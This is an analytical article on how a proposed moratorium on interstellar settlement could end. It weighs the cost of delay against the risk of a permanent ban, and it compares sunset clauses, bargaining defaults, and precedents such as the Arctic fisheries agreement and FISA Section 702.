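# How a moratorium on cosmic expansion could end

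## What a moratorium on cosmic expansion would forbid, and why it needs an end

A moratorium on cosmic expansion is a temporary ban on launching probes to settle other star systems and on claiming resources there. It would last until humanity had decided how to use those resources. The idea comes from a small, recent literature about the world after advanced AI, and no state or international body has adopted it. "Expansion" here means the spread of people and their machines. The expansion of space also matters, because it carries distant galaxies away faster than any probe could follow. The *reachable universe* consists of the galaxies that a probe leaving now could still reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, estimate that it contains about 10 billion galaxies, with around 100 billion stars in each.

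The ban would not cover every craft that leaves the solar system. NASA's two Voyager probes have already entered interstellar space, but they would be exempt because they carry nothing that could build an outpost. A settlement probe would be covered because it would carry machinery for turning local rock and starlight into an industry. The ban would also allow mining and power generation within the solar system. This gap matters because whoever controlled most of the Sun's energy would be best placed to launch when the ban ended.

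The moratorium needs to forbid both claims and launches. If the law forbade only claims, a party could occupy a star system and wait for the others to accept it. Under a ban on launches alone, governments and companies would spend the waiting time filing claims to stars nobody had visited. Those claims would influence any later *allocation*, meaning an agreed rule for who may use which resources beyond the solar system, or what share of them.

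A hypothetical treaty illustrates the other parts such a ban needs. Suppose a hundred states agree to launch no settlement probes, and to recognise no claims beyond the solar system, until their assembly adopts an allocation by a two-thirds vote. They set up an inspectorate to watch for launches, which is the *enforcer*, an institution or AI system with a narrow mandate to prevent breaches. Adoption of the allocation is the *end condition*, the event or finding that ends the ban under its own terms. The assembly is the *deciding body*, because it alone may declare the end condition met. If the assembly never reaches a two-thirds majority, the ban continues, so continuation is the *default*, which is what happens if nobody decides anything. If the ban instead lapsed after thirty years unless the assembly renewed it, the default would be for the ban to end. The default affects the bargaining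 long before any vote, because each party compares every offer with what it gets if the talks fail.

A superintelligent AI, one far beyond human ability, could enforce the moratorium instead of human inspectors. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes such an AI, with duties modelled on the philosopher Robert Nozick's minimal "night-watchman state". The paper suggests thinking of this system as the centrepiece of a treaty between the United States and China.

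### Why anyone proposes a ban

The case starts from the self-replicating probe, a machine nobody has built that would travel to another star, copy itself using material there, and send the copies onward. According to *Galactic exploration by directed Self-Replicating Probes* (2012), this requires a propulsion system that reaches about one per cent of the speed of light and an AI system that can reproduce itself from the resources of most star systems. Neither existed in 2012, and descriptions of the self-reproducing system were largely conjecture. According to the paper, the probe could be a collection of different machines that can together reproduce the whole set, rather than a single machine that divides like a bacterium, as is commonly imagined.

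MacAskill and Moorhouse think advanced AI would supply what is missing. They argue that AI able to do the work of human researchers could compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, and that automated industry would follow, first on Earth and then in space. They judge that settling other stars would then be "remarkably feasible". *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), a paper about looking for alien probes, also treats self-replicating machines as the obvious way to spread through a galaxy, and cites a 2022 article by Ellery whose title calls them "imminent". All of this is extrapolation, because nobody has yet demonstrated a machine that reproduces itself from raw rock.

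Energy looks like a smaller obstacle than engineering. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that the minimum energy needed to accelerate 10 billion probes of 1 kg each, one for each reachable galaxy, to 99 per cent of the speed of light is less than the Sun emits in a minute. A mass m at speed v has kinetic energy (γ − 1)mc², where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²). At 99 per cent of light speed γ is about 7.1, so one kilogram needs about 5.5 × 10¹⁷ joules and 10 billion kilograms need 5.5 × 10²⁷. The Sun emits about 3.8 × 10²⁶ joules every second, so it emits that much energy in roughly 14 seconds.

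The energy needed to launch the fleet, fourteen seconds of the Sun's whole output, equals about a thousand years of all the sunlight that falls on Earth. Only an industry spread around the Sun could launch a fleet of that size quickly, and such an industry would be hard to hide. But a single probe's kinetic energy equals only about three seconds of Earth's sunlight, and because the probe copies itself, one might be enough to settle a galaxy. An enforcer that watched only for giant installations could miss it.

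Slower probes need far less energy still. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) gives 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, or 12.5 gigawatt-hours, for a 10 kg probe at one per cent of light speed. A large nuclear reactor generates that much in about half a day. Such a probe would travel 100 light years from the Sun in about 10,000 years and cross the disk of the galaxy in about 10 million.

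These figures count only the energy of motion, not losses in the launcher or the fuel a probe needs to slow down at the far end. They also depend heavily on the probe's mass. The 2012 paper cites a design that Freitas published in 1980, which weighed around ten million tonnes with its fuel. MacAskill and Moorhouse defend their much lighter probe by pointing out that two grams of a medium that stores information as densely as DNA could hold the genomes of 10,000 species and the brain maps of a million people, with room to spare. They add that an acorn weighs about a gram and grows into an oak. But an acorn germinates in soil that other organisms have prepared, while a probe would have to make computer chips out of bare rock.

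If each of the 10 billion fast probes weighed 10¹⁰ kg, like the 1980 design, instead of 1 kg, the fleet would need about 4,500 years of the Sun's output instead of 14 seconds (again an illustration). One ship of that weight, at one per cent of light speed, would still need less than a thousandth of a second of the Sun's output. So the claim that somebody could soon reach other stars is more secure than the claim that somebody could reach every galaxy at once.

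The reason for a ban is that the first claims might last for ever; cheap launches alone would not justify one. Nobody who starts later at the same speed can catch a probe already under way, and once it has arrived, defending its star system may be easier than attacking it. MacAskill and Moorhouse give two reasons: distance removes most motives for attacking a neighbour while increasing the resources an attack would need, and a defender could surround a star with dust that would almost certainly destroy anything arriving near light speed. If they are right, whoever launches first fixes the ownership of star systems indefinitely. This would be *lock-in*, a state of affairs that, once reached, is extremely hard to change for a very long time.

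They caution that they know of no standard treatment of the question, and that popular portrayals of interstellar war suggest the opposite. A dust cloud also takes time to lay, so a settlement a few years old might fall easily to the next arrival. If attack turns out to be easier, there is still a case for agreeing on rules before departure, because early claims would be insecure and the claimants would have reason to fight over them.

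Racing could also waste the resources at stake. *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026), from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a free-for-all in which parties burn more and more energy to push probes closer to light speed. For example, going from 99 to 99.9 per cent of light speed takes three and a half times the energy and saves about 23,000 years on the way to the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away. If the first to arrive owns the galaxy, the gain justifies the extra energy, and rivals have reason to match it. The paper leaves open how large the waste would be, since nobody knows how quickly anyone could harvest most of a star's energy.

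### The proposals and the law as it stands

The philosopher William MacAskill responds to these worries with proposals in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). He expects that without a deliberate choice the rule will be "seizers keepers", meaning that whichever country or company grabs the resources first keeps them. He also thinks that nobody yet has the wisdom to pick the right rule, so he looks for ways to delay the choice. One is a clause in any new space law or treaty that would require international agreement for travel beyond the solar system and for claims to resources there. Another version would permit such travel only if someone had verified that its purpose was science and not acquiring resources. In *Better Futures* (2025), the collected edition of the essays, MacAskill credits the idea to the philosopher Toby Ord.

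The exception for science would be awkward to police. A craft that only flies past a star and photographs it poses no difficulty, but a probe that copies itself to map the galaxy has the same hardware as a settlement probe, and its owners could repurpose it by radio after launch. A workable exception would have to limit what a scientific craft can build, whatever its owners intend.

MacAskill also suggests "if... then" agreements, in which states agree now to restrictions that take effect only after a trigger. One of his triggers is the start of an intelligence explosion, a very rapid acceleration of AI progress once AI systems do the research themselves. Another is the space economy reaching one per cent of the size of Earth's. Such agreements are appealing if, as he presumes, the relevant parties regard very rapid space expansion as vanishingly unlikely within 10 to 30 years, because they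 would then be giving up something they do not expect to want.

These triggers determine only when a ban starts. The conditional clause does contain an end condition, international agreement, but doesn't specify how many states must agree, or to what. If all must agree, every state becomes a *veto holder*, a party that can block a decision alone, and the ban continues by default. A sample rule in MacAskill's notes would instead stop any single country or company from harnessing most solar output, or claiming most accessible star systems and galaxies, "this century". Its end condition is a date, so the ban would lapse automatically. It is also a much weaker ban, since a company could take a billion galaxies without claiming most of them.

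MacAskill presents these ideas as unvetted and expects some to prove misguided. He also thinks the world will probably not choose to delay. He guesses that widespread settlement will follow only a few years after people realise it is coming, which would leave little time to draft an end clause if the work started only then.

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967, the main international agreement on space, already bars states from appropriating outer space or celestial bodies, whether by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. This prohibition has no end date, and the treaty names no later settlement to replace it. A state may withdraw on a year's notice, but this releases only that state and does not settle who gets what. The treaty does not forbid launches, and it declares space free for all states to explore and use. According to MacAskill's essay, it is unclear which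 private uses would violate the treaty, and in 2015 the United States passed a law that lets its citizens and companies own and sell what they extract from asteroids, the Moon and other bodies. The treaty therefore covers at most the half of the moratorium that concerns claims.

### Ending too early and never ending

An end clause can fail by allowing launches before anyone has settled the questions the moratorium was meant to settle. Even one early launch may be too many, because a fast probe is hard to recall. Suppose a probe leaves at 99 per cent of light speed and a year later the parties radio it to turn back. The signal gains on the probe so slowly that it arrives 100 years after launch, when the probe has already travelled 99 light years and could have settled any star within that distance. A probe travelling at one per cent of light speed would leave more time to reconsider, because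 it would need over 400 years to reach even the nearest star and a faster craft could overtake it.

The clause can also fail by never releasing the parties it binds. This error has no particular date, because each further year of waiting may be sensible on its own, and the mistake is a run of such years that nobody can stop. Some writers already object to the waiting itself; *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* counts delay as a loss of potential human lives. In the past, people have usually been able to escape bad permanent rules because enforcers grew lax or governments fell. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe how "treaty bots", AI systems that verifiably enforce an agreement between two parties, could remove that escape, since they might keep enforcing the agreement indefinitely even if both parties came to regret it. Such systems would be excellent at stopping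 early launches, but they would enforce a drafting mistake just as reliably, such as a voting threshold that nobody can reach or a deciding body that no longer exists.

Guarding against one of these errors tends to make the other more likely. If the ban lapses by default, a party that wants to launch can obstruct the talks until it does, whereas if the ban continues by default, a party that opposes all expansion can obstruct them indefinitely. How serious this is depends on the condition for ending the ban, and there are four main candidates. The ban could end on a fixed date unless the parties renew it, under a *sunset clause*. It could end when the parties settle their competing claims by agreeing on an allocation. It could end when humanity completes a *long reflection*, a proposed period of deliberation about values before irreversible steps such as interstellar settlement. Or it could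 end when safeguards are ready, such as a *nightwatchman*, a proposed AI system that every probe would carry to enforce a short list of universal prohibitions where it lands.

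## Comparing the cost of waiting with the cost of never leaving

Each way of ending the ban involves some extra delay and some chance that the ban never ends. Comparing the two requires a common unit, and the simplest is the share of the reachable universe lost. By that measure, a very long delay loses less than a small chance of never leaving.

### What a year of delay costs

Because the expansion of space is accelerating, the reachable universe shrinks every year. Ord (2021) calculates in *The Edges of Our Universe* that a light signal sent today could eventually reach galaxies that are now up to 16.5 billion light years away. This radius shrinks by about one light year each year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is about 3 divided by 16.5 billion, which Ord gives as roughly one part in 5 billion. That is three galaxies a year out of some 20 billion.

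A probe limited to a tenth of light speed could reach only a thousandth as much matter as one travelling at nearly light speed. The percentage of reachable matter lost with each year of waiting barely changes, though, because the slower probe's smaller reachable sphere shrinks in the same proportion.

At Ord's rate, waiting a century would put about 2 parts in 100 million of the reachable galaxies out of reach. The loss would be 0.02 per cent after a million years and one per cent after 50 million. Ord puts it at about 20 per cent after a billion years and 80 per cent after 10 billion. After about 150 billion years, nobody could leave the Local Group, the 55 or so galaxies, including the Milky Way, that gravity holds together.

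Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, thinks the relative loss from waiting is what matters, though he grants that losing entire galaxies every year might seem to call for "a desperate rush". On his view, a year's delay is worth it if it improves the speed of the probes, the chance of surviving until launch or the quality of what people eventually build by even one part in 5 billion. For example, probes that could hold 99.9 per cent of light speed instead of 99 would reach nearly 3 per cent more galaxies, which would justify a delay of more than 100 million years.

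These figures assume that dark energy, the unknown cause of the acceleration, keeps a constant density. *Encyclopedia of Astrophysics* (2025) places the boundary at the same distance as Ord does, and notes that it exists only if the expansion accelerates. If the acceleration stopped permanently, there would be no limit on the number of reachable galaxies, and waiting would lose even less. If dark energy instead grew stronger over time, it could eventually tear galaxies and even atoms apart, and a civilisation would have less time to wait. Ord says that measurements fit a constant density to within about 10 per cent, but can't yet exclude the alternatives.

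### Bostrom's exchange rate

Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light, so a late start wastes energy even in galaxies that stay within reach. In *Astronomical Waste*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2003) estimated this loss for the Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own. He assumed that it contains about 10 trillion stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, the supercluster could hold 10²³ people at a time. If each person lived for a century, or about 3 billion seconds, every second of delay would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers powered by the stars could run simulated minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

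Bostrom concludes from these numbers that reducing existential risk matters more than haste. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades, so whether settlement happens at all matters far more than when it starts. He defines an existential risk as one that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. He says that reducing this risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of over 10 million years. He doesn't show the calculation, but one per cent of a billion years is 10 million.

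Bostrom was writing about the pace of technological development, not a moratorium. But a permanent ban on settlement would fit his definition of an existential catastrophe, because it would confine humanity to one star out of at least 10²¹. Later writers often use his title phrase for the value lost through failed or flawed expansion rather than through delay, as EA Forum's *Astronomical waste* points out.

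His loss and Ord's have different causes, so a careful estimate is the sum of the two. Suppose, for illustration, that the resources would stay useful for a billion years. Each year of delay then wastes a billionth of that time, five times the loss from receding galaxies. With both losses counted, a one per cent chance of never leaving is as bad as about 8 million years of delay, instead of the 50 million that Ord's rate gives alone.

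### The break-even point

A moratorium also has benefits, or nobody would propose it. The following illustration includes them. Let the value of the future be 1 if everyone may launch today. A moratorium lasts *d* years and has a probability *p* of never ending. If it does end, the future that follows is better by a fraction *g*, perhaps because the parties have agreed on an allocation instead of racing. With *r* as Ord's yearly loss of 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, and with a future confined to the solar system counting for roughly nothing, the expected value is

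(1 − *p*)(1 − *rd*)(1 + *g*).

When all the quantities are small, this exceeds 1 if *g* is greater than *p* + *rd*. Suppose the ban is meant to last a century and has a one per cent chance of becoming permanent. To be worthwhile, it must improve the future by just over one per cent, and nearly all of that improvement is needed to offset the risk of permanence. The century's delay is only as bad as a one-in-50-million chance of never leaving.

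One possible end clause would lift the ban after 100 years, with a 1 per cent chance of failing for ever. Another would take 10,000 years, with a 0.9 per cent chance of failing for ever. By this calculation the second is better, because the extra delay loses two parts in a million and the safer exit saves one part in a thousand. Nobody can estimate such probabilities to a tenth of a per cent, but a drafter who accepts the assumptions should put far more effort into making the exit reliable than into bringing the date forward.

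### How long a ban could hold

Somebody would probably break the ban long before 10,000 years had passed, a flaw in the second clause that the formula leaves out. Suppose there is a 0.1 per cent chance each year that someone launches a settlement probe that the enforcer fails to stop. The chance that the ban survives *n* years is then 0.999ⁿ, which falls below one half after about 690 years. By then the reachable universe has shrunk by only one part in 7 million. The table gives the same calculation for other illustrative rates.

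| Chance of a breach each year | Years until a breach is more likely than not | Share of reachable galaxies lost by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 69 | 1 in 72 million |
| 0.1 per cent | 693 | 1 in 7 million |
| 0.01 per cent | 6,931 | 1 in 720,000 |
| 1 in a million | 693,000 | 1 in 7,200 |

A breach need not ruin everything, so how much harm it does depends on what else the parties could have done. Suppose they could end the moratorium today on acceptable terms, and a breach would make the future 10 per cent worse than that orderly ending. At a 0.1 per cent yearly risk of breach, each further year of waiting loses one part in 10,000 of the future's value, which is half a million times the loss from receding galaxies. A one per cent chance of never leaving is then as bad as about 100 years of delay, instead of 50 million, and the 10,000-year clause becomes much worse than the 100-year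 one.

No evidence supports 0.1 per cent or any other rate, and the rate could change. It could rise as launches become cheaper and more parties acquire the industry needed for them, or fall as the enforcer improves. If it started at 0.1 per cent and halved every century, the chance of a breach ever occurring would be only about 18 per cent.

### What the figures assume

The long delays seem to lose little value mainly because Ord and Bostrom do not discount the future, meaning that they give a benefit the same weight however late it comes. At a discount rate of one per cent a year, a single year of delay lowers the value of the future by one per cent, as much as a one per cent chance of never leaving does. Bostrom says his conclusion can accommodate some discounting, but the rate would have to be tiny. At a rate of one part in a million a year, a one per cent chance of never leaving would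 still lose as much value as about 10,000 years of waiting.

Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly reject discounting for moral goods, but the astronomer Milan Ćirković claims in *The nutshell kings* (2022) that nobody seriously doubts the need for it in studies of the future. The disagreement may be smaller than it looks, because people discount for different reasons. Someone who thinks a happy life in a million years matters as much as one today can still give later benefits less weight, because humanity may die out before they arrive. A drafter should count that risk against waiting.

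The cost of waiting depends on what people may do in the meantime. Ćirković (2019), in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, cites a traditional estimate of 1 in 100 million a year for an asteroid impact that causes human extinction. This is 50 times Ord's yearly loss. But the moratorium would leave the solar system open, and self-sufficient settlements on Mars or in orbit could survive an impact on Earth. Natural risks would therefore be an argument against the ban only if they threatened the whole solar system. Ćirković's example is a collision with an old neutron star or a black hole, which he calls highly improbable.

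Another assumption is that value grows in proportion to resources. Bostrom needs only a weaker version, in which some significant part of what matters keeps growing as more people live good lives. If nothing were gained beyond the Milky Way, waiting billions of years would lose very little, because the Milky Way is not receding from us. Never leaving the solar system would still lose nearly everything, since the galaxy gives out about 100 billion times as much power as the Sun. Diminishing returns therefore reduce the loss from delay, but they would justify a permanent moratorium only if they set in so early that one star is almost enough.

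One star might well be enough for the people alive now. If the Sun's output were shared equally among 8 billion people, each would get about a quarter as much power as all the sunlight that falls on Earth. On a "person-affecting" view, an outcome can be better only if it is better for somebody, so failing to create future people is no loss. Bostrom argues that someone with this view should care more about speed, because living people benefit from settlement only if they survive until it happens. He estimates a chance of at least one per cent that technology will let some of them survive that long, and thinks they might then use enormous resources to expand their minds and lengthen their lives. But most of that progress could come from work within the solar system, which the moratorium allows.

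In *Should we colonize (interstellar) space?*, Gottlieb (2023) adds that a moderate version of the view, which gives future happy lives some weight but less than present ones, still makes the stakes astronomical. He conservatively expects 10¹⁵ future people, so even a heavily reduced weight for each adds up to a great deal.

The unused starlight may matter less than Bostrom's opening image of suns heating empty rooms suggests. Ord estimates that stars will radiate less than 0.1 per cent of their mass as light. Dropping matter into a black hole would release 5.7 per cent of the matter's mass as light, if the necessary machinery could be built. For a civilisation that could do this, the missed starlight would be a minor loss. Ord also describes a reason to delay using energy. The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information falls with temperature, and the universe is cooling, so the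 same energy could power far more computation in the distant future. Other physicists dispute the benefit, and hardware that works at such temperatures may be impossible. A civilisation would still have to secure the matter first, so this argument supports leaving early and delaying only the computation.

### Whether staying would be a loss

The break-even calculation gives a future within the solar system almost no value beside a future spread across galaxies. Ćirković himself once argued against the thinking behind this. His paper *Against the Empire* (2008) contrasts an "empire-state", which keeps expanding, with a "city-state", which stays compact and uses its resources better. He expects advanced civilisations to resemble the city-state, because he argues that the urge to spread comes from natural selection and that people who were no longer biological would lose it. He also argues that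 interstellar expansion would take a lot of resources, and that wars over occupied systems would take even more. Expansion might destroy living worlds, he adds, and the forces needed to run an empire could be turned against its own citizens.

Ćirković also denies that the Sun's death would force anyone to leave. Fusion converts less than one per cent of a star's mass into energy, and the gravitational field of the burnt-out remnant holds at least ten times as much energy. But the city-state doesn't quite fit a permanent ban, because he allows it to bring resources home from nearby systems and to move over very long periods. A treaty that forbade all claims beyond the solar system would prevent both. His argument better supports the claim that people might choose to stay than the claim that they should be forced to.

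Others expect settlement to do active harm. Émile P. Torres, a philosopher then publishing as Phil Torres, argued in *Space Colonization and Suffering Risks* (2018) that settlers would diverge into many species with different cultures and religions, which would live in constant fear of one another and often fight. Torres compared this to Thomas Hobbes's state of nature, in which people without a common ruler are always ready for war. Hobbes's remedy was a sovereign strong enough to keep the peace, but a ruler could hardly do that if orders took thousands of years to arrive.

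The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes a broader case in *Dark Skies* (2020), which Gottlieb lists among the works predicting catastrophe. Deudney fears that even colonies within the solar system would make war more likely, and that the ability to steer asteroids away from Earth would also let someone aim them at it. If he is right, a moratorium that applies only beyond the solar system starts too far out. His argument gives little support to keeping that ban for ever, because the worst dangers he describes would arise while it was in force.

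In a 2019 reply to Torres, Ćirković argues that descendants who had moved beyond biology would also leave behind inherited aggression, although he concedes that rival goals and ideologies could still cause conflict. He ridicules Torres's talk of weapons that could destroy galaxies, on the grounds that unbinding the Milky Way's stars would require converting the mass of more than 3,000 Suns entirely into energy. He adds that Torres's reasoning would also justify repressive control of people on Earth, since they too can diverge and fight.

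The point about weapons is sound, but Torres's argument doesn't depend on galaxy-destroying weapons. A war confined to a few star systems could still kill more people than have ever lived. A better answer to the fear of war is that defence may beat attack between the stars, which would give Torres's settlers less reason to fear a first strike. But strong defences would also keep outsiders from stopping rulers who tortured their own settlement's inhabitants.

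The second danger, that settlement would increase suffering, does not depend on war. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of astronomical future suffering*, thinks that settlement would probably increase total suffering. The version published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with preventing large-scale suffering, includes a scenario in which settlement spreads wild animals to other worlds, where they would starve and be eaten, as happens on Earth. Reducing Suffering's *Omelas and Space Colonization* draws on Ursula Le Guin's story of a joyful city whose happiness depends on the misery of one child. It argues that readers who think such a city should not exist ought to reconsider their support for settlement, since almost any real future in space would be worse.

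These worries do not depend on negative utilitarianism, the minority view that reducing suffering takes priority over creating happiness, although Ćirković (2022) dismisses them as a product of it. A person who weighs happiness and suffering equally should also oppose settlement if she expects more suffering than happiness. According to Gottlieb, whether the future is good in expectation depends on how much weight suffering gets and on how much happiness and suffering there will be. *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* argues that the future is good in expectation, but agrees that almost all the value or disvalue at stake lies in futures with space settlement. The disagreement is partly about morality and partly about what settlers would do, and no existing evidence settles the second question.

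Lowering the estimated value of settlement does not change the break-even point between delay and permanence, as long as the value stays positive. If settlement is worth only a tenth of what Bostrom supposes, the losses from delay and from never leaving both shrink by a factor of ten, and their ratio stays the same. If its value is negative, both losses become gains, and the best moratorium is one that never ends. A party with slight doubts about settlement can therefore accept the same end clause as an enthusiast, but a party that expects settlement to be a disaster would be glad if the clause never took effect, and so has reason to draft it badly.

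Most of the sceptics don't go that far. Kovic (2021), in *Risks of space colonization*, warns that settlement could create orders of magnitude more harm than all the good humanity could achieve, yet also calls it humanity's best chance of long-term survival. He wants working rules for space before settlement begins, but doubts that anyone will establish them in time. Ćirković considers such calls for delay empty unless someone says how long is enough. He rejects "Until we solve all problems on Earth" as an answer because there will always be some. Tomasik expects settlement to increase suffering, but advises against opposing other people's hopes of going to space because so many care about them. He would rather work on making settlement less cruel if it happens, which gives him a reason to bargain over the terms for ending a ban.

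## Ending the moratorium on a fixed date

A fixed date is the simplest end condition to write and the easiest to check. The drafters still have to decide how long the term should be, what clock should measure it and, most importantly, what happens on the last day if the parties have not reached an agreement.

### The length of the term and the clock

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill recommends that every major new law or institution end after a set period, such as 20 years, unless people reauthorise it. His reason is that advanced AI could enforce commitments indefinitely. He finds such limits especially compelling in some cases, including the use of space resources.

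He borrows the idea partly from Thomas Jefferson, who proposed a limit of 19 years. In *Thomas Jefferson to James Madison*, a letter of September 1789, Jefferson started from the principle that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living". Usufruct is a right to use something without owning it, so each generation may manage the earth but may not bind the next. He concluded that a majority's decision is valid only until most of the adults alive when it was made have died. He calculated how long that takes from the naturalist Buffon's mortality table. A society with 23,994 births a year would contain 348,417 people over 21, and half of them would be dead in 18 years and 8 months, which he rounded up to 19 years.

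The method's answer depends on how long people live. If everybody lived to exactly 80, adults' ages would be spread evenly from 21 to 80, and half of them would be dead in about 30 years. If medicine ended ageing, the method might give no limit. Jefferson's principle also counts against some ways of ending the ban. He thought a legislature could grant land or monopolies for its own time but never in perpetuity. If the ban lapsed and the first arrivals kept whole galaxies for ever, the generation that let it lapse would have granted those galaxies in perpetuity.

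The loss of receding galaxies is negligible over any term the parties are likely to consider, so it is little help in choosing a length. The drafters would do better to ask how long the parties need to reach agreement and how likely somebody is to break the ban in the meantime.

They also have to choose when the term starts. If states sign a 20-year ban in 2030 and settlement probes become practical in 2049, the ban restrains people for only one year. If probes become practical in 2060, the ban expires before it restrains anyone. Starting the term at a trigger, as in MacAskill's "if... then" agreements, would avoid both problems.

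MacAskill also mentions measuring the term in "subjective" time, so that a law would end after a certain amount of computation. This has some appeal if AI systems can do centuries of thinking in a few calendar years, since 20 years would then allow far more deliberation than the drafters expected. But it makes the length of the term very hard to predict. Suppose the ban ends once the world has done 1,000 times as much computation as it did in the ban's first year. If the yearly amount never grows, the ban lasts 1,000 years. If it doubles every year, the ban lasts about 10 years, and if it quadruples every year, less than six.

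Computation is also easier to manipulate than a calendar. A party eager to launch could run useless work in its data centres to end the moratorium sooner, and a party that wanted the ban to last could hide some of its computation. Even an accurate count wouldn't measure deliberation, because most of the computation might go into entertainment or designing probes. The treaty could require both 20 calendar years and the set amount of computation, which would guarantee a minimum term, but somebody would still have to inspect the data centres.

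### What happens on the last day

A fixed date may only mark the start of negotiations. MacAskill's example of a successful temporary commitment is Intelsat, the international project that built the first global network of communications satellites. Its founders set it up in 1964 under "interim agreements". Negotiations for "definitive agreements" began five years later, and those agreements took effect in 1973. According to MacAskill, making the first agreements temporary helped to bring in countries other than the United States.

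The interim agreements stayed in force during the talks, so the satellites still had an operator throughout the four years of bargaining. The members also needed one another, since a global telephone network is of little use without foreign countries to call. A party that could settle galaxies alone would have much less reason to return to negotiations. Other dates have even less effect than Intelsat's. After a set year, a review of the Antarctic mining ban becomes easier to obtain, and the whaling moratorium has continued past the date set for its review.

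Jefferson wanted laws to expire automatically, and he rejected the objection that a later generation can always repeal a law it dislikes. He argued that factions take over public councils, bribery corrupts them and representation is unequal, so bad laws stay in force even when most people oppose them.

In *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson*, his reply of February 1790, Madison pointed out that the same obstacles could prevent people from renewing a good law. If the laws of property expired before the legislature acted, he expected "the most violent struggles" between those who wanted to restore the old arrangement and those who wanted a new one. He also expected property to lose value as the date approached, and the uncertainty to favour the more enterprising members of society over the rest. He preferred continuation as the default, based on tacit assent, meaning that people accept an established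 law unless they positively object.

Madison's fears apply well to a ban on cosmic expansion. Everyone would know exactly when launching became legal, and every party able to build probes would have them ready. A probe that left later at the same speed could never catch up, so no party could risk launching even a week late. A ban with a fixed end date might therefore produce the race it was supposed to prevent, between better-prepared competitors.

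The lapse date would also affect the talks years beforehand. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) explains why, using the example of an official who wants the largest possible budget and can put a single take-it-or-leave-it proposal to the voters. If they reject it, spending goes to a level already fixed by law, which political scientists now call the *reversion point*. A voter accepts any proposal that is at least as good for her as the reversion point, so the worse the reversion point is for voters, the larger the budget the official can get approved. For example, voters may approve far more school spending than they want if rejecting the proposal would leave the schools with no budget.

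Before 1987, Oregon voters who rejected a school district's proposed levy often faced a reversion point of zero or close to it. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter?* that the change sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the alternative.

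Suppose two parties are dividing the reachable galaxies, which are worth 100 in total. In a race, the party with the better launchers would get 60, the other would get 20, and the remaining 20 would be wasted. If the moratorium will lapse into a race unless the parties reach a deal, the leader will refuse any deal that gives it less than 60. If they equally split the 20 they save by not racing, the leader gets 70 and the other party gets 30.

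Now suppose the leader expands its industry around the Sun, as the ban allows, until it would win 75 in a race and its rival only 5. The same bargain gives the leader 85 and its rival 15. The leader has gained 15 by rejecting every offer and waiting until the deadline. A rival that expects this may have to offer 85 at the start.

If the ban continues by default, neither party gets anything beyond the solar system if they fail to agree. The leader's faster probes then no longer strengthen its bargaining position, and splitting the gains equally gives each party 50. But if only one party could make proposals, it could demand nearly everything, because the other would prefer a few galaxies to none. A treaty that continues the ban by default should therefore let every party propose an allocation.

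Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2022) show in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Polity* that control of the agenda can matter even more than the default. In their model, one person makes a series of proposals, adapting each to the result of the previous vote, and gets her favourite outcome whatever the initial default was. The result holds for a wide range of disputes, including ones about how to divide something. It applies most naturally to an assembly that can revise an allocation many times before anyone leaves. The default still matters a great deal if it permits launches, because the probes in a race cannot be called back in time for such revisions.

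The other weakness of continuation is that opponents of all expansion have no reason to accept any offer, and no rule about proposals can fix that. The drafters could try to avoid both problems with a fallback allocation that takes effect on the last day, such as equal shares for all states. But no state would then accept less than its equal share, and the drafters would have made much of the decision that the moratorium was meant to postpone. A fallback might work better if every party disliked it about equally, since they would all gain by agreeing on something else.

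### Three deadlines in practice

The closest existing model is a ban on an industry that has not yet started. The *Agreement to prevent unregulated high seas fisheries in the central Arctic Ocean* (Fisheries and Oceans Canada) keeps commercial fishing out of an area that ice covered all year until recently. Its parties are the European Union and nine states, including the United States, Russia and China. The agreement lasts for an initial 16 years, then continues for five years at a time unless a party formally objects, either at the last meeting before the current period ends or in writing at least six months before it ends. According to the Government of Canada's official copy (2018), the agreement took effect on 25 June 2021, so the first period ends in June 2037.

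The agreement has survived a difficult decade for diplomacy. Balton (2026), in *This Arctic fishing treaty has kept Russia, China, and the US working*, reports that the parties have met every year since 2022, and that Russian experts have attended each time despite the war in Ukraine. Balton chaired the negotiations, so he is not a neutral source, but the meetings are on record.

The parties seem to have missed one of their deadlines. They promised to adopt rules for exploratory fishing within three years, by June 2024, but Balton describes those rules as still in development in June 2026. The delay has done little harm, because no party may authorise exploratory fishing until the rules exist.

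Two features of the Arctic agreement would transfer badly to space. A single objection stops an extension for everybody, so the party most eager to launch could end the ban alone. If each party had a 5 per cent chance of objecting at each renewal, an agreement with 10 parties would have a 60 per cent chance of surviving the renewal, and one with 100 parties less than 1 per cent. The stakes are also lower in the Arctic. The agreement describes commercial fishing there as unlikely to become viable in the near future, so the parties are giving up little, and the agreement will not be seriously tested unless the fish arrive before 2037.

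American surveillance law has the opposite default. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act allows intelligence agencies to collect the communications of foreigners abroad, and it lapses unless Congress renews it. Congress has extended it regularly since passing it in 2008. According to New Hampshire Public Radio's *Congress extends controversial surveillance powers for 10 days* (2026), a five-year renewal and an 18-month renewal both failed in April 2026, and Congress extended the law only until the end of the month. Bloomberg Government's *Congress Approves Six-Week Patch of Controversial Spy Powers* (2026) reports a second short extension, to 12 June.

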